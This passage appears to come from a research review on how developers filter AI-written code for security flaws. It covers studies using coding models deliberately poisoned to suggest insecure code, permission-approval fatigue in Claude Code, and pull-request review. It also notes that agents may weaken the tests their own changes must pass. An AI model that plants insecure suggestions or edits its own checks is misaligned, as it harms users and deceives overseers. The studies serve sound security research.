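Participants in all three groups overestimated the security of their programs. They rated it 5.23 out of 7 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, though the average program had about three of the five flaws. Perry and colleagues likewise found higher confidence among people with an assistant, but in this experiment the programs written with Gemini were also slightly more secure.

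### Deliberately insecure suggestions

Researchers can measure how many flaws developers filter out by giving them an assistant altered to suggest insecure code. *Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a study of 30 professional developers with an average of ten years' programming experience. Ten used a generation tool that wrote whole pieces of code from a description, ten used a completion tool that continued the code they were typing, and ten had no tool. The researchers had altered the model behind both tools to suggest insecure code for the study's tasks, and they didn't tell the participants.

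The developers wrote code to encrypt Social Security numbers, search a student database and look up the internet address of a domain. The last task involved running a system command, so careless code could let an attacker run other commands on the same machine.

| Flaw in the finished code | No tool | Completion tool | Generation tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed encryption key | 4 of 9 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
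| Weak encryption mode | 1 of 9 | 3 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| SQL injection | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Command injection | 2 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

*One person without a tool did not complete the encryption task.*

People who used the generation tool had 34 of the 40 possible flaws in their finished code, and 33 of those came from accepting a suggestion. People who used the completion tool had 24 flaws, 13 of them from suggestions. People without a tool had 16 of 38 possible flaws. How much code a tool writes at once may explain part of the gap between the two tools, because users of the completion tool still wrote much of the code themselves.

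Security expertise gave only limited protection. Four people in each group worked in cybersecurity. In the group with the generation tool, those four people's code had 12 of 16 possible flaws, compared with 22 of 24 for the other six.

SQL injection was the exception. Nine of the ten developers without a tool wrote code with this flaw, so insecure suggestions could hardly make the result worse. In the opening formula's terms, the developers' own flaw rate, h, was about as high as the model's.

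The experiment had no group with an ordinary assistant, so it cannot fully separate the effect of insecure suggestions from the effect of having a tool. Still, the researchers traced almost all of the flaws in the generation group to the suggestions. Participants had no apparent reason to prefer the insecure versions, and they would probably have accepted a randomly generated key as readily as a fixed one, provided the code worked. If so, a model that stopped suggesting fixed keys would remove most of those flaws from code written this way. This conclusion infers the effect of a helpful change from the effect of a harmful one, and it applies best to short tasks in which people copy most of the code.

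Warnings can prevent some of the damage from insecure suggestions. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) studied 76 freelancers on a password-storage task. In three of the four conditions, participants had an assistant that recommended MD5, an outdated hash function that gives passwords little protection. Security prompts, warnings about insecure suggestions and published guidelines all made participants more aware of security. Even so, 32% of those notified of the insecure suggestions accepted a weak one, mistakenly believing it was secure. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes this as a failure to overcome over-reliance, although the figure also implies that about two thirds of those people avoided the weak suggestions.

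### The same model with its alternatives on display

A developer normally sees only the code a model outputs, although a safer choice may have been among the alternative tokens it could have generated. Anaya González, Rothkopf and colleagues (2025) built *HILDE*, an assistant that shows developers these alternatives.

Suppose a developer asks for a function that registers a new user. The model writes code that hashes the password with SHA-256, which is so fast that an attacker who steals the database can try huge numbers of guesses. HILDE highlights the name of the hash function. When the developer clicks on it, HILDE lists other functions with a short explanation of each. One is scrypt, which makes guessing much slower. If the developer picks scrypt, the model rewrites the rest of the code to match.

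Deciding what to highlight is hard because a model's uncertainty can be high for a trivial choice, such as a variable name, and very low for an insecure function that appears often in its training data. Highlighting every uncertain token overwhelmed people in early tests and missed some dangerous choices. HILDE therefore uses a second, smaller model to rate how much each alternative would change the program, and highlights only a handful of important decisions.

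To test it, the researchers asked 18 people, 16 of them students, to complete two short tasks with HILDE and two with an ordinary assistant. Both assistants used the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, and half the participants started with each. The ordinary assistant could show up to five complete versions of the code, but didn't explain how they differed. The researchers asked only for code that participants would be comfortable publishing, and didn't tell anyone to focus on security.

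The 18 participants left an average of 2.67 vulnerabilities each with HILDE and 3.89 with the ordinary assistant, a reduction of 31% (p = 0.01). All but two of the 72 solutions passed their basic tests, so HILDE's advantage did not come from code that didn't work.

The session records suggest why the code improved. Participants deliberately repaired 30 insecure suggestions with HILDE and 12 with the ordinary assistant. The model's candidates included stronger hashing functions, but the ordinary assistant suggested only SHA-256 without a salt (a random value that makes each stored password harder to attack). As a result, all the password code participants wrote with that assistant used insecure hashing.

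In one C task, participants had to write code that reads a person's name. The model suggested `scanf`, a function that can write past the end of the memory set aside for the name. One participant using HILDE noticed the highlighting, read that `fgets` limits the number of characters read, and chose it. A participant using the ordinary assistant looked through alternatives that included safe ones, vaguely remembered hearing that `scanf` was insecure, and accepted it anyway.

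HILDE was less successful when the list contained a partial fix. In a task that restricted file access to one folder, participants often chose an alternative that blocked `../` in file names. None of them chose the function that also detects symbolic links, which are shortcuts that can lead from inside the folder to a file outside it. The only person who fixed the whole problem used the ordinary assistant and consulted external documentation.

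With HILDE, participants spent an average of 76 seconds considering a suggestion before accepting it, compared with 36 seconds with the ordinary assistant. They also took about two minutes longer to finish a task, though that difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053). Several said they would prefer the ordinary assistant when they wanted a quick answer. In everyday work, people might therefore ignore the highlights or turn them off.

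The 31% reduction probably overstates what HILDE would achieve in ordinary programming, because the researchers chose tasks on which the model tended to write vulnerable code and tuned HILDE slightly towards security decisions. The effect on trust is unclear. The paper describes trust in AI-written code as significantly higher with HILDE, but the average it reports is lower with HILDE (3.39) than with the ordinary assistant (3.72).

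Both conditions used the same model, which is the experiment's most useful feature for studying pass-through. A benchmark that scored only the model's first answer would have given both assistants about the same score, yet their users finished with different numbers of vulnerabilities in their code. An assistant can therefore lead to safer code without any improvement in the model's benchmark score.

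### Benchmark gains and faster programmers

*The RealHumanEval* (Mozannar, Chen and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how benchmark gains carry over to users, although it measured speed and not security. The researchers gave 243 people, mostly students, 35 minutes to complete as many short programming tasks as they could, using one of seven models or none. The models' scores on the HumanEval benchmark differed widely, so the researchers could compare benchmark gains with gains for users.

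People without a model took an average of 400 seconds per task. Those with GPT-3.5 took 78 seconds less, while those with CodeLlama-7b, the weakest model, took about 10 seconds more. No model clearly increased the number of tasks people completed. Participants attempted more tasks with a model's help, but the researchers suggest that the session was too short for the extra attempts to lead to more completed tasks.

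The time savings were not proportional to the benchmark gains. The chat version of CodeLlama-34b scored 19% higher on HumanEval than the chat version of CodeLlama-7b, and its users completed tasks 22.8% faster. GPT-3.5 scored 85% higher than CodeLlama-34b, but its users were only 8.3% faster, with a confidence interval from 11.2% slower to 24.6% faster. GPT-4o brought no clear gain over GPT-3.5, although the researchers tested it later and did not randomly assign people to it.

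Part of the reason may be that HumanEval gives the model a complete description of the task, whereas in the experiment the model had only what the participant had typed. Many participants complained that suggestions ignored the context, and these complaints were not much less common with GPT-3.5. Even a more capable model cannot follow requirements it has not been given, including security requirements specific to one application.

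Acceptance rates were a poor guide to how much a model helped. Participants accepted 5% of the inline suggestions from CodeLlama-34b and 9% of those from CodeLlama-7b, yet tasks took less time with the larger model, and the smaller one saved no time.

Security gains could carry over to users better than these time savings did. To save time, a developer has to read a suggestion, understand it and fit it into the program, whereas a developer who copies a safe password function benefits from its safety without noticing it. Oh and colleagues' results support this, since people copied insecure code without noticing the danger. But if developers rewrite the code or build the dangerous part themselves, a safer suggestion may have no effect.

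### What a direct trial would need

Participants in a trial comparing an ordinary model with its hardened version should not know which one they have. The researchers would also need to test each model alone on the same tasks. Jost and colleagues don't report how often the two versions of Gemini write the five flaws on their own, so even a clear difference between their users would not show how much of the difference between the models carried over to the users' code.

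Such a trial would need about 30 working programs in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a cut of a quarter in the number of flaws, if scores varied as much as they did among the Gemini users. Detecting a cut of a tenth would require about 175 in each group. A trial the size of the Gemini experiment could therefore detect a substantial benefit but would probably miss a small one.

The result could depend heavily on what the researchers tell participants about security. In the online password study by Yardim and colleagues, 32 of the 40 people who received no security instruction stored passwords in readable form in their first submission, compared with nine of the 40 who received one. If everyone in a trial heard that security mattered, the ordinary model might look better than it would in daily use, and hardening might appear to add little. Running the trial with and without the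 instruction would show whether a safer model mainly helps people who would not otherwise think about security.

Coding agents would need a different set-up, because people give them whole tasks and review the changes afterwards. *VibeJam* (Balepur, Chen and colleagues, 2026) releases a platform for such studies. Participants build websites with a coding agent, and researchers can choose the model behind it. The platform records the prompts, the agent's changes and whether the participant accepts them.

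In its first realistic study, 13 students used the platform to make 22 websites with games, sending the agent about 13 prompts for each. Their websites scored higher for enjoyment, creativity and style than those the agent made without them, even when the agent received seven follow-up prompts based on its own ideas. Users can evidently change an agent's finished work a great deal, but the researchers did not check the websites for vulnerabilities, so it is unknown whether users also make the work more or less secure.

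## What developers ask for, accept and believe

In ordinary work, developers write their own requests and decide how closely to read the code they get back. Interviews, observed sessions and usage records suggest that they seldom ask for security and that they approve most of what agents propose, even though many say they don't fully trust the tools.

### Requests that leave security out

*From Preventive to Reactive* interviewed 15 professional developers about security and AI tools, then watched 14 of them work with a Google coding agent running on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could choose between adding a function that updates a user's profile, setting up a new project, and repairing an upload function that mixed up different users' files. None of the task descriptions set security requirements.

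None of the 14 participants mentioned security in their first prompt, although they had all just discussed it in the interview. (Another passage in the paper says 12 of the 14 didn't mention it.) Only two participants caught a flaw that the task hadn't pointed out. One read the new profile code and saw that it took the user's identity from the incoming request instead of the login session, so anyone could edit another person's profile by sending that person's ID. The other finished the repair and then asked the agent whether any security concerns remained, and the agent raised the risk of attackers flooding the service with traffic. The remaining 12 either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had vulnerabilities.

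Lack of knowledge is a poor explanation for leaving security out of prompts. Most participants had said in the interview that they didn't fully trust AI with security-sensitive code, and most rated their trust between 4 and 7 out of 10. Some could name the relevant types of flaw but still didn't mention them in their prompts. The researchers conclude that developers have shifted from thinking about security when they specify code to thinking about it when they review code.

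The study is small, and its participants were entry-level and mid-level developers recruited partly through acquaintances. One of them said the same output would not have been good enough at work, so people may be more careful with their own projects. But the interview had just reminded everyone about security, which should have made them more careful. The result also agrees with the larger experiment by Mousavi and colleagues, in which few freelancers mentioned security to the assistant.

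If developers rarely ask for security, benchmarks whose prompts don't mention it, such as Veracode's, are a better guide to everyday code than those whose prompts tell the agent to follow security best practices. A security instruction that developers must type themselves will also seldom affect deployed software, however well it works in tests. The benefit of a safer model or a harness with built-in security instructions doesn't depend on developers asking for security.

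Some participants had developed their own precautions without guidance from their employers, so protection varied from person to person. One had taken away the agent's permission to write files, and another began by writing a configuration file with rules on code style and error handling. Experience didn't reliably predict who would catch a flaw, but there were only two successes, hardly enough to show a pattern.

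Developers interviewed when these tools were fairly new also used them heavily despite their doubts. Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, interviewed 27 software professionals between July 2023 and March 2024. Almost all used AI assistants, most of them daily, and most mistrusted the security of the suggestions. They typically read the code first, then ran it and fixed what didn't work. About half said colleagues also reviewed it.

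Participants mostly checked whether the code worked. Some looked specifically for security problems, but one said they didn't check security at all, and another thought functions of a few lines raised no security concerns. The vulnerable login query in the opening example is only two lines long. Klemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may also overstate how carefully they check. Their participants mostly used ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot for limited pieces of code, and reading everything is harder when a coding agent changes many files at once.

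### What an acceptance rate counts

The acceptance rate for inline suggestions is the number of suggestions a developer inserts divided by the number the editor displays. A simple count includes suggestions that the developer deletes a minute later. Acceptance is harder to measure in chat because a developer may copy half an answer or retype it. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Rexin and colleagues, 2025) gives this difficulty as one reason for not using acceptance rates to measure trust.

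Companies seem to publish few current figures for inline suggestions, but there are several for agents. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often users approve an agent's requests for permission to take actions such as running a command, and how often they reject the plans it presents before starting work. *SWE-chat* covers almost 18,000 sessions that open-source developers agreed to share, and measures how much of the agents' code reached a commit, which is a saved change to a project.

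| Measure | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Permission requests that users approve | 97% | Anthropic |
| Plans that users do not reject | 61% | Anthropic |
| Agents' code that reaches a commit | 59.4% | *SWE-chat* |
| The same, in vibe-coded sessions | 65.0% | *SWE-chat* |
| User prompts without pushback or an interruption | about 50% | *SWE-chat* |

The first, second and last rows all describe Claude Code, so one product's "acceptance rate" can range from 50% to 97%, depending on the measure. A user may approve every command in a session and then leave the resulting code out of the commit. In the *SWE-chat* records, users discarded about 30% of the code that agents wrote, and agents rewrote most of the other code that didn't survive.

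A high acceptance rate doesn't show that code is safe. Users kept more of the agent's code when vibe coding than when they wrote some of the code themselves (65.0% compared with 55.9%). This could mean that the agent's output was better or that users examined it less. But the vibe-coded commits had more scanner-detected flaws per line than the jointly written ones, though the two kinds of project may have differed in other ways.

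*SWE-chat* found that users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts, whether or not they were vibe coding, often by correcting the agent or reporting that something had failed. It doesn't report how many of these complaints concerned security. A user who only runs the application will notice a broken button but probably not a missing permission check, so frequent complaints may do little to remove vulnerabilities.

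A high acceptance rate does not show that developers trust the tool. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) point out that trust is an attitude, whereas acceptance is a behaviour that also depends on time pressure, the task and the consequences of a mistake. A developer with a deadline may accept code they distrust, or a rough draft they plan to rewrite. Baltes and colleagues add that some papers that treat acceptance as trust have co-authors from companies with a commercial interest in wider use of the tools.

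### Whether developers reject flawed code more often

How much developers filter out depends on whether they accept flawed code less often than sound code. Suppose that a share m of the model's suggestions is flawed, and that developers accept a share a of the sound suggestions and a share b of the flawed ones. The flawed share of the accepted code is then

m·b / [m·b + (1 − m)·a]

If 40% of a model's suggestions are flawed (m = 0.4) and developers accept flawed and sound suggestions equally often, 40% of the accepted code is flawed, whatever the overall acceptance rate. If they are half as likely to accept a flawed suggestion as a sound one, that share falls to 25%.

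Good filtering also reduces the benefit of a better model. If m falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the flawed share of accepted code falls by 20 percentage points without filtering, but by only 14 points (from 25% to 11%) with it.

Public usage records don't seem to give separate acceptance rates for flawed and sound code, perhaps because someone would first have to find the flaws. *Aware but Unprepared* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) gives an indication from a study with planted flaws. In the study, 61 undergraduates from a security class used Bifröst, which combines a code model altered to suggest insecure code with a report that later explains the flaws. The students didn't know the model had been altered, and the tasks didn't mention security.

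In the first task, encrypting data, the model suggested ECB, an insecure mode that encrypts identical blocks of data identically and so leaves patterns visible. In the second, running system commands, it suggested a setting that can let an attacker add their own commands. Of the 61 students, 58 had the insecure choice in their code in the first task and 60 in the second, although 51 had completed a security course.

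Before the tasks, 31 of the students said they distrusted the security of AI-generated code, but 28 of them still submitted the insecure encryption. The other three were the only students who avoided it, and Park and colleagues suggest that scepticism is a useful first step. That may be right, but the evidence is weak, because all three would come from the distrustful group by chance about one time in eight.

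Two of the three students who avoided the flaw had named a secure encryption mode in their request. The third received the insecure suggestion and replaced it, and was also the only student to avoid the flaw in the second task. So of the 59 students who didn't ask for a secure mode, 58 submitted the insecure one. Even if these students had accepted sound code every time, their acceptance rate would have been only slightly higher, so they can hardly have favoured it over flawed code.

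The study had no group with an unaltered model, so some students might have chosen the insecure options anyway. The researchers also judged the submitted code with static analysis instead of tracing each flaw to a suggestion. But Oh and colleagues got similar results with professional developers, who also kept most of the planted flaws when a tool wrote whole pieces of code for them.

After reading their reports, 15 of the 21 students whose answers Park and colleagues could compare expressed distrust of the tool, up from 10. The researchers didn't test whether these students then wrote safer code. There is reason to doubt it, since most of the students who already distrusted the tool in the first part of the study had still submitted insecure code.

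### Approving what an agent does

Permission requests give users a chance to stop an agent before it acts. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Claude Code originally asked by default before every file write and command. Users approve 97% of such requests, which may be reasonable, since most are probably for routine actions. Anthropic nevertheless suspects that many users approve by reflex, and notes that users reject plans far more often. They may find it easier to judge whether a plan matches what they want than whether a command is dangerous.

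Many users reduce the number of permission requests or turn them off. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets certain commands run without permission, and many of those rules were broad enough to allow almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission requests turned off.

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), an Anthropic study reprinted by The Greek Courier, reports that experienced users let Claude Code run without approval more often than new users, but also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They may still be paying attention, watching the work as a whole and stepping in when something looks wrong. Some of the increase in running without approval may also come from people adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves.

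Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid testers to find out whether people stop dangerous actions. Partway through a coding session, the text of one permission request changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The commands shown later were no safer, so the decline probably reflects fatigue or habit. Anthropic says everyday users average 20 hours a week with Claude Code, so they may be just as prone to it.

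These figures give a rough estimate of how much users filter. If they approve 97% of ordinary requests and 86% of dangerous ones, and 40% of what they see is bad, then 37% of what they approve is bad. The two approval rates come from different groups of people, and a dangerous command is not the same as a vulnerability in code. Real users might also be more careful than the testers, who had no project of their own to protect. But people may filter flawed code even less, because a missing hostname check is much harder to notice than a plainly destructive command.

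Anthropic published this test to support replacing most permission requests with an automatic check called auto mode, so it had an interest in the result. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and it became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans in August 2026. Users can still choose to approve each action themselves.

Auto mode blocks actions that are destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own environment, so it wouldn't stop an agent from writing a login function with an SQL injection flaw. Under the old default, users had to approve each file as the agent wrote it. Removing that step gives them one fewer chance to notice such a flaw, but if they were approving nearly everything, they probably weren't catching many.

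### What developers say about trust

Surveys show that many more developers use AI tools than trust them. Stack Overflow's *2025 Developer Survey Reveals Trust in AI at an All Time Low* (2025) summarises more than 49,000 responses. According to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026), 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, but 46% distrusted their accuracy, compared with 33% who trusted it and 3% who trusted it highly. Our World in Data notes that the respondents are not a random sample of developers, because frequent Stack Overflow users are more likely to see the survey.

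Google's 2025 survey of software professionals found a similar gap between reliance and trust. In Google's *How are developers using AI?* (2025), 65% said they relied on AI at least a moderate amount, while 24% trusted it a lot or a great deal, according to Global Finance's *Developers On AI*. Another 30% trusted it only a little or not at all.

It is unclear whether trust is rising or falling. ADTmag reports that trust in accuracy among Stack Overflow's respondents fell from 40% to 29%. The 29% is lower than the 33% from the same survey, so the two must be counted differently. TechTarget (2025) reports that in Google's survey, the share with little or no trust fell from 39.2% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, which suggests that trust was rising, but the share with at least some trust also fell, from 87.9% to 70%. The two 2024 figures add up to more than 100%, so the categories probably changed between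 years and neither trend is reliable.

People who use AI more often tend to trust it more. In Stack Overflow's *Domain expertise still wanted* (2026), 47% of weekly users said lack of trust in the results was a barrier to learning with AI, compared with 38% of daily users. Using AI may build trust, or people who already trust it may use it more.

Shah and colleagues measured the same people's trust over time, which helps separate these explanations. They surveyed 71 computer science students before and after a lecture with an exercise in GitHub Copilot, and again after a 10-day project in which the students added a feature to a large existing program. Trust rose on average. Students said seeing Copilot produce correct code increased their trust and incorrect suggestions reduced it. After the project, they also felt that Copilot needed a competent programmer to do some of the work by hand.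 The study had no comparison group, and the lecture taught students how to use Copilot, so using it may not have been the only cause of the rise in trust.

Most of these surveys ask about accuracy or trust in general, which can differ from trust in security. In the survey by Park and colleagues, 39% of the students trusted AI-generated code to work, but only 18% trusted it to be secure. Two of those who trusted its security said they did so because the code worked.

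### When relying more on a better model is justified

Developers' stated trust in a tool can differ from how much they rely on it, and both can differ from how much reliance is justified. The professionals in *From Preventive to Reactive* expressed only moderate trust but relied on the agent heavily. Reliance is justified if the tool is good enough for the task and the developer has good evidence of that.

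Baltes and colleagues draw on psychology and philosophy to distinguish calibrated trust from justified trust. Trust is calibrated when it matches the tool's actual reliability, and overtrust is trust that exceeds it. Someone who trusts a good model without knowing anything about it has trust that is calibrated by luck but not justified, because they would have trusted a bad model just as much. Trust can also be justified but mistaken, for example if a developer relies on a credible performance report that turns out to be forged.

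On this view, developers should check a better model's code less, at least in some cases. Suppose, using invented numbers, that checking a piece of code costs $20 of a developer's time and finds 30% of flaws, and that each missed flaw costs $500. If 40% of the model's code is flawed, a check saves $60 on average (0.4 × 0.3 × $500) and is worth doing. If a better model reduces the flaw rate to 10%, the check saves only $15, which is less than it costs, so it makes sense to skip it.

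In that example, the deployed code is also safer, because 10% of it is flawed without checking, compared with 28% of the old model's code after checking. More generally, if the model writes all the code, people can stop checking it without deploying more flaws as long as the model's flaw rate has fallen by a larger percentage than checking used to remove, which is 30% here. A drop from 40% to 30% would not be enough, because it is only a 25% reduction and would leave 30% of the deployed code flawed, up from 28%.

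Whether checking is worthwhile also depends on how much a flaw would cost. If a flaw in a login page would cost $50,000 instead of $500, checking the better model's code still saves $1,500 on average. Developers who relied on the model only where justified would therefore keep checking login pages closely after they had stopped checking routine code. The participants in *From Preventive to Reactive* trusted routine code and security-critical code to a similar degree.

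Trust in the security of a model's code also has to rest on evidence about security. Most developers regularly see whether the code works but seldom learn whether it has a vulnerability, so their trust is likely to follow how well it works. In Endor Labs' SusVibes results, Claude Opus 4.6 was much better than Claude Sonnet 4 at writing working code, but that code was hardly any more likely to be secure. A developer who became less careful because the newer model's code worked much more often would have trusted it too much.

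Later Anthropic models wrote safer code, so developers would have been justified in relying on them somewhat more. But a developer who judged only by whether the code worked could not have detected the improvement in security. They would have needed security results for the kind of code they write, such as a record of the flaws that reviewers and scanners found in the model's earlier work on the same project.

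## How people and tools review AI-written changes

For many changes, pull request review is a person's last chance to notice a flaw before release. Public records show how long people take to review agents' changes and how often they comment, but not how many vulnerabilities they find. Many changes are merged with no sign that anyone read them.

### What a review leaves on record

A reviewer reads the description, the changed lines and the results of the automated checks, then approves the change, asks for edits or rejects it. *VeeReview* (Dautovi and Wu, 2026) points out that passing tests are not enough for this decision, because the reviewer also needs evidence about the change's purpose, the logic it alters and the other parts of the system it connects to. That evidence is hard to judge, and two raters who assessed 25 pull requests for it agreed only slightly more often than they would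 have by chance.

Researchers can't observe how carefully someone reads, so they rely on what the platform records: how long the pull request stayed open, how many comments and formal reviews it received, and whether the reviewer requested edits or merged it. All of these are ambiguous. A pull request may stay open for a day because someone is studying it or because nobody has looked at it. A reviewer who leaves no comments may have read every line and found nothing wrong. The best measure for security would be the share of flaws that reviewers found, but calculating it requires finding the flaws they missed.

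In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read the records of 717 pull requests by agents in popular open-source projects. Of the 364 that people had merged, 288 (79%) had no visible cycle of feedback and revision. In 28 others, the agent revised its code after feedback, and in another 28, a reviewer edited the code directly. Reviewers mostly intervened because of missing tests, configuration or the project's conventions, and less often because of what the code did.

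The number of rejections is also a poor measure of how many flaws review finds. Of the 353 rejected pull requests, 36% had clearly failed on technical grounds, for example by breaking tests. Another 31% were closed for reasons such as duplication or inactivity, and the remaining 33% were closed with no visible reason.

Some AI-written changes get no human review. *Co-Modifying Application Code and Deployment Infrastructure* (2026) found that 43% to 56% of agents' changes that modified both an application and the system that deploys it entered the main code without human review. Even among outside contributors, the odds of human review were 64% lower when an agent had written the change, so project owners merging their own work doesn't fully explain the lack of review. The risk is greatest when the change also edits the automatic checks, because the agent may have weakened the tests its own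 code has to pass.

### Agents' security-related changes

Siddiq, Zhao and colleagues (2026) conducted the most detailed study of how people treat agents' security work, *Security in the Age of AI Teammates*. They started with 33,596 pull requests that five coding agents had opened on GitHub up to the third quarter of 2025. They searched the titles and descriptions for security terms, read the 2,598 matches, and kept the 1,293 whose main purpose was to prevent, detect or repair a security problem. One of these fixed a redirect that attackers could use to send visitors to any site.

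Project maintainers merged 61.5% of the AI agents' security-related changes on which they reached a decision, compared with 77.3% of the agents' other changes. Security-related changes took a median of 3.9 hours to close, compared with under seven minutes for the others. They also received an average of 2.5 comments, compared with 1.0 for the others. The figures varied greatly between agents.

| Agent | Merged, security | Merged, other | Median hours to close, security | Median hours to close, other |
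|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 86.6% | 85.8% | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Cursor | 76.5% | 74.5% | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Claude Code | 58.6% | 73.6% | 5.13 | 1.71 |
| Devin | 52.1% | 55.8% | 23.76 | 7.68 |
| Copilot | 49.6% | 55.5% | 18.32 | 12.87 |

Siddiq and colleagues conclude that people examine agents' security work more strictly, but maintainers merged security-related changes less often than other changes mostly because of their size. Security-related changes were usually larger, judging by the length of their descriptions, and maintainers merged large changes less often whatever their subject. If the other changes had the same mix of sizes as the security-related ones, maintainers would have merged about 66% of them, and the gap in merge rates would have been about 5 percentage points instead of 16.

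The mix of agents also affects the gap in merge rates between security-related and other changes. Codex wrote most of the other changes but less than a quarter of the security-related ones, and maintainers merged its work of both kinds quickly and often. Comparing each agent's security-related changes with its own other changes gives an average gap of about 4 percentage points, close to the 4.3-point gap for pull requests by human authors. The merge rates therefore give little reason to think that maintainers are especially suspicious of agents' security work.

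The difference in waiting time is more convincing. Every agent's security-related changes took longer to close than its other changes. Among large changes, the median time to close was 16.5 hours for security-related ones and 5.7 hours for the rest. Maintainers probably spend more time on changes they recognise as security-related, though some of the time before a change closes may be waiting.

The differences between agents partly reflect how people use them. About 81% of Copilot's security-related changes answered an existing issue in the project, compared with 2% of Codex's. Peralta and colleagues found reviewers' feedback or edits in 29 of 49 merged changes by Copilot, but in only one of 167 by Codex. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) also reports that Copilot's changes received the most human reviews, an average of 3.6 each. A developer who starts Codex and merges its change within minutes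 may have read the code before opening the pull request, or may not have read it at all.

These figures don't measure the catch rate in the opening formula, because Siddiq and colleagues selected changes that were openly about security and didn't check the merged code for flaws. A hidden vulnerability is more likely to arrive in an ordinary feature, such as a booking page that lets users cancel each other's bookings. That change would fall under "other", and half of the changes in that group closed within seven minutes.

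Direct evidence about missed vulnerabilities predates coding agents. *Why Security Defects Go Unnoticed during Code Reviews?* (2021) compared 516 reviews in Google's Chromium OS project that had caught a security defect with 374 that had missed one. The researchers assembled the two groups separately, so the numbers don't give a catch rate. Reviewers were more likely to catch a defect when the review took longer, and more likely to miss one when the change covered more directories or when they had done more reviews. The paper recommends spreading reviews more evenly to avoid fatigue. If agents lead to larger and more frequent changes, human reviewers could miss more flaws even without trusting the code more.

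### Sound fixes and their supposed author

Reviewers can also wrongly reject good code. Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026), in *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, tested whether people judge a security fix by who wrote it. The experiment involved 111 master's students and 14 professionals, and the researchers analysed 93 valid responses, including those of all 14 professionals.

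Each participant saw four real vulnerabilities in open-source Java programs. One was a flaw in unpacking ZIP archives that let a crafted archive write files outside the intended folder. For each vulnerability, participants compared two fixes and chose the better one. GPT-4o had written one and Claude 3.7 Sonnet the other, but participants didn't know this. Both fixes passed the tests, and the researchers had checked by hand that they removed the vulnerability without changing what the program did.

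Participants favoured fixes that they thought preserved the program's existing function and that they understood. When they rated one fix a point higher than the other on a five-point scale, the odds of choosing it were multiplied by about 2.6 if the rating was for preserving function and 2.5 if it was for understanding how the fix removed the vulnerability. Of their written explanations, 45% mentioned security and 36% mentioned how easy the code was to understand. Professionals mentioned security less often (27%), perhaps because the researchers had told everyone that both fixes passed the tests.

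After each choice, the researchers falsely told participants that a person had written one of the two fixes and let them choose again. Participants switched in 12 of 186 cases (6.5%) when the fix they had chosen was labeled "human", and in 32 of 186 (17.2%) when the other fix was. This difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.004). Some people would have changed their minds on a second look anyway, as they did in the 12 cases where they switched away from the "human" fix, so the label itself accounts for roughly 11 switches per 100 choices.

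The whole effect came from the students. Professionals switched in two of 28 cases under either label, but there were too few cases to rule out the bias among professionals. In 73% of all explanations for their final choice, participants didn't mention who had written the fix.

Distrust of AI-written code can be reasonable when a reviewer can't judge the code and knows that the tool often fails. One participant, a self-described non-expert, switched to the fix labeled "human" because it was unclear how well anyone had instructed the model. But most of the people who switched had already compared the two fixes and preferred the one they then gave up, and they learned nothing new from the label about how either fix worked.

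Switching did no harm in the experiment because the other fix was also sound. A real project may have no other fix, and rejecting a sound one leaves the vulnerability in the software until someone writes another. In Siddiq and colleagues' data, maintainers merged only 54% of the agents' vulnerability fixes, the lowest rate for any kind of security-related change. Nobody has checked how many of the rejected fixes were sound. Distrust makes software safer if it leads people to read more closely and reject more flawed changes, but it only slows the work down if they reject sound and flawed changes equally often.

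### Whether reviewers look less carefully as flaws become rarer

If models write code with fewer flaws, reviewers will find fewer and may stop looking as hard. Psychologists have studied two tendencies that could cause this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output instead of checking for oneself. The low-prevalence effect is the tendency to miss things more often when they are rare.

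The evidence for the low-prevalence effect comes from visual search, in which people look for a target such as a weapon in an X-ray of a bag. In an artificial baggage-screening task described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, people were four times as likely to miss a target when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that untrained people can miss 40% or more of targets that appear in at most 10% of images. Training doesn't remove the effect, since researchers have found it in radiologists and airport screeners, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. The same paper says that drivers notice road hazards less often when hazards become rare.

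When targets are rare, people decide more quickly that nothing is there (Godwin, Menneer and colleagues, 2015, *Understanding the contribution of target repetition and target expectation*), which partly explains why they miss them. Their attention also drifts, and Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*) blame this for most of the misses. People may also demand stronger evidence before they report a target, which Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026, *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*) call a shift in criterion. A code reviewer who does this might notice an odd database query but assume it is probably fine.

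Even a strong effect of this kind might not cancel the benefit of a safer model. In the baggage task, targets became 50 times rarer and people became four times as likely to miss each one, so the number of missed targets per 1,000 bags still fell by 92%. The danger is greater for flaws that have not become rarer. If reviewers relax because a new model has stopped writing SQL injections, they may miss more of the permission errors that the model and its users still make.

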